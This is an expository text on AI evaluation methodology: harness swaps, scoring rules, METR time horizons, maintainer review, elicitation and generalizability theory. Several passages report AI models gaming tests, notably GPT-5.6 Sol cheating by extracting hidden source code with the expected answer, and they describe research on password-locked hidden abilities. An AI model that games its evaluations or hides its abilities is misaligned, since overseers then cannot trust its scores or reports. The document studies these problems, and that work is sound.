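OpenAI's experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol has the opposite gap, since it reports only $S_{00}$ and $S_{11}$. Compaction might account for most of the gain, or it might add little on its own if the harness has already discarded the reasoning worth summarising. Most swaps of complete harnesses have the same problem, with more components changing at once. Codex CLI and Terminus-2 differ in their instructions, tools and context handling, and the CAIS results can't show which of these differences helped GPT-5.4 nano so much.

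Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Five choices with two options each give 32 set-ups, and ten give 1,024. The cheapest Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000. At that price, running each of 32 set-ups once would cost more than half a million dollars, and repeating the runs to measure noise would add to that.

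## Scoring the same runs under different assumptions

An evaluator can also keep the same runs and change only the way they are scored. All the results come from the same transcripts, so neither the model's behaviour nor run-to-run variation can explain a difference between them. This method isolates the effect of the evaluator's framing, including the assumptions behind the scoring rule and the statistics. It can't show how the model would have behaved if the evaluator had told it about a different rule.

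### Cheating and the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, summarises a model's performance on software tasks as a *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. The test suite has about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. In a form equivalent to METR's own, it is

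$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

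In June 2026, METR had trouble applying this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such runs.

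| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

A hypothetical example shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 8 honest successes, 6 successes by cheating and 6 failures. Its success rate is 40% (8 of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 57% (8 of 14) if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, and 70% (14 of 20) if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two.

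The curve then magnifies the difference. Solving the formula for $h$ gives

$$h=t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.6$, roughly what METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the three success rates correspond to horizons of about 8, 26 and 66 hours. This is only an illustration, because a real fit uses tasks of every length and re-estimates $\beta$ each time. But when success falls slowly with task length, a modest change in scores on long tasks can multiply the horizon.

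Counting cheating as failure is the right way to measure how often the model completes tasks within the rules. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro suggested that Opus 4.8 could have written most of the fixes it looked up. Counting cheating as success gives the same credit for finding an answer as for producing one, which makes little sense for a test of software skill.

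Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. In the invented case, if cheating had been impossible and the other 14 runs had gone the same way, the model would have succeeded in 8 to 14 of the 20 attempts. The transcripts alone can't show whether its success rate would have been above or below 50%.

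The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that Sol's horizon is either below or far above that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more. Only five tasks in the suite are that long, so the comparison would be unreliable even without the cheating.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer, so the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing among the three horizons. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

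METR believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Re-scoring Sol's runs can't show how it would have done if the instructions had prohibited cheating more clearly.

### Choices in fitting the curve

Time horizons depend on statistical choices even when everyone agrees which runs passed. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Correcting this mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

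METR then tried other reasonable choices. They had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.6, at that time the model with the longest horizon.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12.0 hours |
| Same slope $\beta$ for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human task times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
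| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours |

The standard method isn't clearly the best of these. METR tested different curves by leaving out a family of tasks, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the omitted family. The curve with one slope for all models predicted best, although several others did nearly as well. The adjustment for errors in task times is much less certain, because it adds artificial errors, measures their effect, and extrapolates back to error-free times.

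METR also replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The curve has to extend past the longest tasks in the suite, so its assumed shape partly determines the estimate.

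These choices mostly shortened the horizons of recent models, but the results stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more, often by a factor of two in either direction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the 2025 results, in which leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, because that range contained only 14 tasks, on publicly known topics. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even inadvertently.

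### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Automatic tests check whether a program behaves as expected. Its maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, whereas the original programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the 18 tasks. The agent had therefore saved some work, but neither a pass nor an outright rejection would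 show this.

That study was small, and its reviewers did not run the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) dealt with both problems. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 patches by five models for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests because the agents had not been told to write any.

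Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted to the maintainers, who approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment reduced the average gap between approval rates and the higher automatic scores from 35 percentage points to 24. After the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

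METR also converted both sets of judgements into time horizons, using rough estimates of how long each task would take a person.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

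GPT-5 ranks second when the runs are scored by the tests, but ties for last when they are scored by the maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, which may explain the lower rank. The order is uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and some of the time horizons fall outside that range. METR considers the large difference in level between the two scoring methods the only robust result. It could not establish whether progress is slower by the maintainers' standard.

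A model may be able to write acceptable code even if a maintainer rejects its patch. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected patch, and METR expects better prompts would fix many of the problems. But the maintainers' decisions are still the better measure of how many finished repairs an unassisted agent will deliver. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

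### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. The paper attracted wide attention for its claim that the models' accuracy collapses beyond a certain complexity.

In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks has $2^N-1$ moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8. The models had to write out every move, and a program counted an attempt as correct only if all the moves were legal and ended in the right position. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to fall sharply at 7 or 8. In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together, most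 models failed with only three pairs. The researchers interpreted these failures as a limit on reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that many of the failures had other causes. Lawsen was clearly right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which leaves no solution with six or more pairs, yet the program marked the models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases, but called the change a refinement and pointed out that performance had already collapsed with three pairs.

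Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. Lawsen first put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to the observed collapse, by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, but corrected this after readers objected. The revised reply suggests that models stop before they reach the limit, and quotes one that wrote that it was stopping to avoid a long answer.

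That may explain some incomplete answers, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came long before the end. With 8 disks, it came after around 40 of the 255 moves. An illegal move is a mistake regardless of how the model handles long answers. The researchers also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the token limit could matter.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. This changes the task as well as the scoring. A model can know the general method, which is in many textbooks, and still lose track while carrying out hundreds of steps. Shojaee and colleagues found that models failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained the method. Writing the program counts as solving the puzzle if "reasoning" means finding a method, but not if it means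 executing the method reliably without tools.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), supported parts of both sides. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time, so no answer had to be long, but the model still struggled at around 8 disks. In River Crossing, the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The model also had little trouble with a boat for two, which Shojaee and colleagues used with three pairs, so the early collapse they reported did not affect all reasoning models of the time.

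Later work doesn't support a fixed limit on how many steps models can carry out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps of a simple task in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently produced plans close to the shortest possible. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-5 Pro among other models, describes a sharp collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi once a solution becomes too long for a model to track.

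More detailed scoring can help explain such failures. *LEAD* (2026) has models write both each move and the resulting position. An evaluator can then distinguish a model that chose the wrong move from one that chose the right move but recorded the new position incorrectly.

### All-or-nothing marks and sudden abilities

A collapse can look sudden partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing $T$ moves is

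$$P(\text{all correct})=p^T.$$

The 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves. A model that is 99% accurate on each move solves it only 8% of the time, and raising that accuracy to 99.9% increases the success rate to 77%.

Models don't actually make errors at a constant rate. In one comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but in fewer than 50 with 12 disks. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would be expected at the same point in both. So although all-or-nothing marking can exaggerate a collapse, it doesn't fully explain the Hanoi results.

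A similar argument was central to an earlier debate about *emergent abilities*, which seem to be absent from small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. They scored the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family in two ways. The ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew when an answer had to be entirely correct, but performance improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens were wrong.

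Jason Wei, who had helped popularise the idea of emergence, replied that people often want exactly the right answer. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 has little use for 37, even though it is close to 38. Du and colleagues (2024) replied more directly, finding that even with continuous metrics, performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. The choice of metric therefore explains some of the jumps but probably not all.

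Partial credit is more useful for predicting when a model will become reliable, because it can show progress while the all-or-nothing score is still zero. The all-or-nothing score matters more to someone who needs the whole task done, since a single illegal move invalidates a Tower of Hanoi solution.

### Faulty tests and defensible disagreements

The scoring program can also be wrong by the evaluator's own standard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. OpenAI had selected tasks that models often failed, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

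In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for solution details that the task did not require. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task text never mentions, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those in the task description. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three faults.

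A model can pass such tests because it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI's findings also affect METR's comparison with maintainers, because METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. That sample was small and not random, while OpenAI looked for problems among the hardest tasks, so both results can be right. If wrongful rejections were more common than METR assumed, the true gap between tests and maintainers would be smaller.

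OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and reject correct work, while others check too little and accept incomplete work, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct a published score. The best reported score had reached 80.3%, above the roughly 70% that would be possible if all the broken tasks were unsolvable, so models must be passing many of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken. The harness comparisons on SWE-bench Pro in the previous section used these tests too, and a strict test may penalise one harness more than another.

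A test that requires an unmentioned function name, an impossible puzzle, and METR's unintended penalty on steep curves are all errors that the evaluators themselves would not defend once they understood them. Informed people can disagree about whether to score by tests or by maintainers' decisions, since each suits a legitimate purpose, and about whether to give every model the same slope.

Errors are not always easy to distinguish from disagreements. In the second audit, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. The judgment is difficult partly because reviewers must decide whether a programmer could reasonably infer a missing requirement from the surrounding code.

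When evaluators find a scoring error, they should correct it and rescore the saved runs. When more than one scoring rule is defensible, they should publish the result under each, as METR did for Sol, or analyse all the reasonable combinations together if there are many. An average of Sol's three horizons would not match any of the rules for treating cheating.

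## Searching for a model's best score

Researchers also vary the set-up to raise the score, as OpenAI did with its settings for ARC-AGI-3. The results of this search, called elicitation, need careful reading because they understate a model's ability when the search is poor and can overstate it when the search is careless.

### Why a low score doesn't rule out an ability

Suppose that capability means the best expected score a model can reach with any feasible set-up. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of feasible set-ups, then

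$$S^*(m)=\max_{s\in\mathcal{F}}S(m,s).$$

Every set-up in $\mathcal{F}$ gives a lower bound on this maximum. A model with an expected score of 40% in one harness has a capability of at least 40% in this sense, and the result puts no limit on what it might score in another. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine, so a score that an agent got by copying the answers doesn't count. Which set-ups are feasible depends on who might use the model, since a criminal group can afford set-ups that a student can't.

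The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network built around the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. The model failed to complete the test, but it got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

This matters most when a score decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. If a developer has promised extra precautions at 60%, one sound result above 60% is enough to show that the model has crossed the threshold. A result of 50% shows that it hasn't only if there is good reason to think that no feasible set-up would add 10 points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with a limit of 2 million tokens and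 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were between those figures, the token limit would determine whether the model was found to have crossed it.

### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much elicitation can improve a model's performance. They reviewed five kinds of techniques: better prompts, tools, programs that organise the model's work, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning, which is a short period of extra training.

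To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each into a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ does as well with a technique as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, the gain is $C'/C$. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. Prompting models to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training.

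Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They relied on the papers that introduced each technique, which probably favour tasks where it works, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. The models are also old, and current ones reason step by step without a special prompt. Davidson and colleagues' policy proposal doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They suggest starting precautions below the dangerous capability level, which leaves a safety buffer for improvements that people find after release.

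METR (2024) turned the search into a procedure. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set, for improving the agent, and a test set, for the final score. On the development set, the evaluator reads the failed runs and sorts the causes:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, as when faulty software cuts off the end of the instructions. The evaluator may correct these even during the final test.
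- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development set but leaves any that appear in the final test.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes on short tasks and run out of tokens on long ones.

Sorting failures takes judgment, and a developer could use that judgment to keep a score down. METR therefore says decisions to exclude or repeat runs should never lower the total. It called the scheme informed guesswork because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked that the three kinds of failure behave as described.

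AISI later wrote a checklist for its own teams, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. According to the checklist, researchers should establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They should also fix obvious faults, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They should record failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly between models or tasks. The best prompt found for last year's model is therefore weak evidence of what will work best on this year's.

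Fine-tuning is an awkward part of this search because it changes the model's weights, so the score describes a slightly different model that somebody could make cheaply from the original. That score is the right one to measure if the developer publishes the weights, if someone might steal them, or if customers can pay for fine-tuning. METR recommended at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, partly because a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in a test.

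Researchers usually can't tell whether elicitation has found everything a model can do, since nobody knows its true maximum. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) got around this by training models to show certain abilities only after a password, then trying to bring out those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. The ranking of methods may not hold for abilities that a poor prompt fails to bring out, since deliberately hidden abilities may be easier or harder to recover.

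### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

The best recent evidence is about how long an agent is allowed to work. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests of older and newer models on private hacking exercises with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, in a harness that used compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones did. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's hypothetical case, the rate rises from 5% to 30% over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The same gain therefore takes more tokens as the budget grows, from 2 million extra at a budget of 2 million to 50 million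 extra at a budget of 50 million.

AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show that success rates rise, but too small to measure them precisely. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the models.

A tight token limit affects long tasks most. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. On a simulated company attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

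The token budget therefore changes estimates of the time horizon. For hacking tasks, AISI defines this horizon as the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, it is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the upward trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI still uses the smaller budget because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, and because a common limit keeps models comparable.

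To see whether this holds outside hacking, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Every model used the same simple harness and attempted each task five times under each condition. The table compares the largest budget evaluators typically use with the one in this study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain |
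|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. That can't explain HealthBench, where a 625-fold increase made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely among models.

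Records of how failed runs ended show whether a higher token limit might have helped. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint exercise by several national institutes, included this question in its analysis. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, when the models learned whether each answer was right, 39% of failed runs on Terminal-Bench used up their tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly all the failures came after the model had repeated essentially the same answer several times, so more tokens would probably have led to more repetition.

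*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the non-profit research institute MIRI, finds that performance eventually levels off as the token budget grows, for models of every release period it examined. But all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. A plateau also applies only to the harness used in the test. A model that keeps repeating the same steps with one harness might make progress with another that has a better system for keeping notes.

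Evaluators can also let a model answer more than once. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, by an average of 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests, but less so for expert questions, because someone who could already mark the answers would have little need for the model.

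A fixed budget can go to one long run or to several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split it among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, so an evaluator who always divided the budget would have underestimated them.

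### Choosing the winner on the test tasks

The lower-bound argument applies to expected scores. Observed scores also include luck, so an evaluator who tries many set-ups and reports the best result is partly selecting for luck.

Imagine several equally good prompts for the earlier case of 100 tasks, each with an independent 50% chance of success, where scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of $k$ scores will average about

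$$50+5c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 prompts, $c_k$ is 1.87, which gives 59.3%. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation falls to about 2.2 points and the inflation shrinks with it.

| Prompts tried | Average best score, 100 tasks | Average best score, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 54.2% |
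| 100 | 62.5% | 55.6% |

If a model's expected score is 50% with every prompt, an evaluator who tries 100 prompts on 100 tasks will still usually report that the model has passed a 60% threshold. The inflation is often smaller in practice because real tasks differ in difficulty.

Running the winning prompt again on the same tasks would remove this inflation, since the luck wouldn't repeat. But it wouldn't remove *overfitting*, where a change helps only with the tasks used to develop it. For example, an evaluator who sees several login repairs fail might add "check for missing passwords" to the prompt. That may raise the score on those tasks in every run, but it wouldn't help the model fix a fault in a payment system.

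The remedy for both problems is to tune on some tasks and score on others. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends two to five tasks for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and evaluators should not look at the final tasks until they have finished tuning. According to METR, a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting.

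Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. If only 25 of the 100 imaginary tasks remain for the final test, the score from one run has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so a model whose true score is 50% could easily get 40% or 60%. Repeating the runs reduces the variation due to chance but doesn't make the 25 tasks more representative of the whole field. The Network offers its percentages only as a rule of thumb, and a developer testing a model against a safety threshold may need to write more tasks.

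Choosing the best result from many prompts distorts an average score more than it distorts evidence that a model can do a particular task. If a model breaks into a practice server and retrieves the hidden file, it has done so no matter how many prompts the evaluator tried first. But a single success doesn't show how often the model would succeed again. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to solve a task only if it did so in at least two separate runs.

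### What developers disclose

Developers have made general commitments about elicitation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said its tests should approximate what an adversary could get from a model with the highest settings and the best available harnesses. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy said the company would consider what realistic attackers could gain from harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Neither commitment specified how many tokens or how much staff time would be enough, so an outsider can't judge from the wording alone whether a particular search was adequate.

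AISI says that some organisations now report limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, but that the practice is not yet consistent. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, says that some published scores omit the budget, the harness and the way the evaluator sampled the answers. It argues that if the budget is not stated, a score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, measures the budget as much as the model. It still accepts the incomplete scores as "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance". That is too generous, because a developer's best result is only a lower bound on what someone else might achieve.

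METR proposed that a third party check the evaluators' work by reading the transcripts of the final test and confirming that each failed run had an explanation and was of a kind the rules allowed the evaluators to leave unfixed. The evaluators would also declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and a second team could test that claim by trying to improve it. Both checks depend on the developer's cooperation before release. AISI has sometimes had that cooperation. Anthropic, for example, gave it two versions of Mythos Preview to test. Researchers without such access can run their own search only after the model is public, when users already have access to any ability the earlier tests missed.

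### Best performance and ordinary use

A heavily tuned score can be a poor guide to what most people will get from a model. In their main results, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model wasn't told which one was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice needs the answer they get to be right. On SWE-bench Pro, the change made no difference, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

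This is a good reason not to advertise a tuned score as typical performance, but the score can still be useful. A safety team wants to know whether any capable and determined user could get dangerous help, while a hospital wants to know how well the model will work for its staff on an ordinary day. According to the Network's guidance, elicitation need not aim for the maximum. For the hospital, the evaluator would only write clear instructions and fix obvious faults, as a competent buyer would. AISI varies how much effort it puts into elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and resources.

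Whether a run counts as tuned or ordinary use also depends on its price. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many businesses would pay for a hard task. Irregular suggests judging such cases by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs at $10 each produce two successes, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for the task, falls as a larger budget lets more runs succeed, and eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A buyer would choose the budget where it is lowest, while a safety team would consider larger budgets, since an attacker with enough money may not care about the price.

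## Dividing score variation among models, harnesses and tasks

Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models, as it did for DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified. But one reversal isn't enough to judge how far to trust the rest of a leaderboard's ranking. Researchers need results from many models, harnesses and tasks, and a way to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each.

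### Generalizability theory

Exam boards have the same problem. Suppose 50 students write essays on four topics and three teachers mark every essay. The marks vary because some students write better than others, which is what the exam is meant to measure. They also vary because some topics are harder and some teachers are stricter. A student may also know a lot about one topic, and a teacher may prefer the plain style that some students use.

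*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for estimating how much variation comes from each of these sources. The students are the *object of measurement*, what the test is meant to compare. The topics and teachers are *facets*, conditions that could have been different. The theory treats them as samples from a larger set of topics and teachers that the examiners would have accepted just as readily. A student's average over that whole set, which nobody observes, is the *universe score*.

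A teacher who takes five marks off every essay doesn't change the students' ranking, but one who prefers a plain style can, because the preference helps some students and hurts others. For a ranking, only effects that differ between students, called interactions, count as error. If the exam has a pass mark, the five-mark deduction counts as error too.

The *reliability* of the ranking, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the variance of the universe scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The error variance shrinks as the average covers more topics and teachers, because lucky and unlucky combinations partly cancel out. Once researchers have estimated the separate variances, they can calculate how reliable a different exam would be, such as one with eight topics and a single teacher.

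### The reliability of a model ranking

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this theory to AI agents. Models take the place of students, tasks the place of topics, and harnesses the place of teachers. If every model attempts the same $n_T$ tasks with the same $n_H$ harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking on one benchmark is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{TM}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{HM}^2}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_H}}.$$

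- $\sigma_M^2$ is the model variance, which measures how much the models differ on average over all tasks and harnesses of the kind in the data.
- $\sigma_{TM}^2$ is the task-by-model variance. It is large if different models are good at different tasks.
- $\sigma_{HM}^2$ is the harness-by-model variance. It is large if some harnesses suit some models much better than others.
- $\sigma_e^2$ is the residual, which covers everything else. It includes run-to-run variation, and also cases where a model solves a particular task only with a particular harness.

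These variances are in log-odds, a scale on which a 50% chance of success is 0, a 73% chance is 1 and an 88% chance is 2. The usual statistical model for pass-or-fail attempts like these fixes the residual variance at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. Researchers estimate the other variances from the results.

Suppose the model variance is 1, the task-by-model variance is 1 and the harness-by-model variance is 0.8. With 100 tasks and one harness, the reliability is

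$$R=\frac{1}{1+0.01+0.8+0.033}\approx0.54.$$

The 0.8 is almost the whole error, and more tasks do nothing to reduce it.

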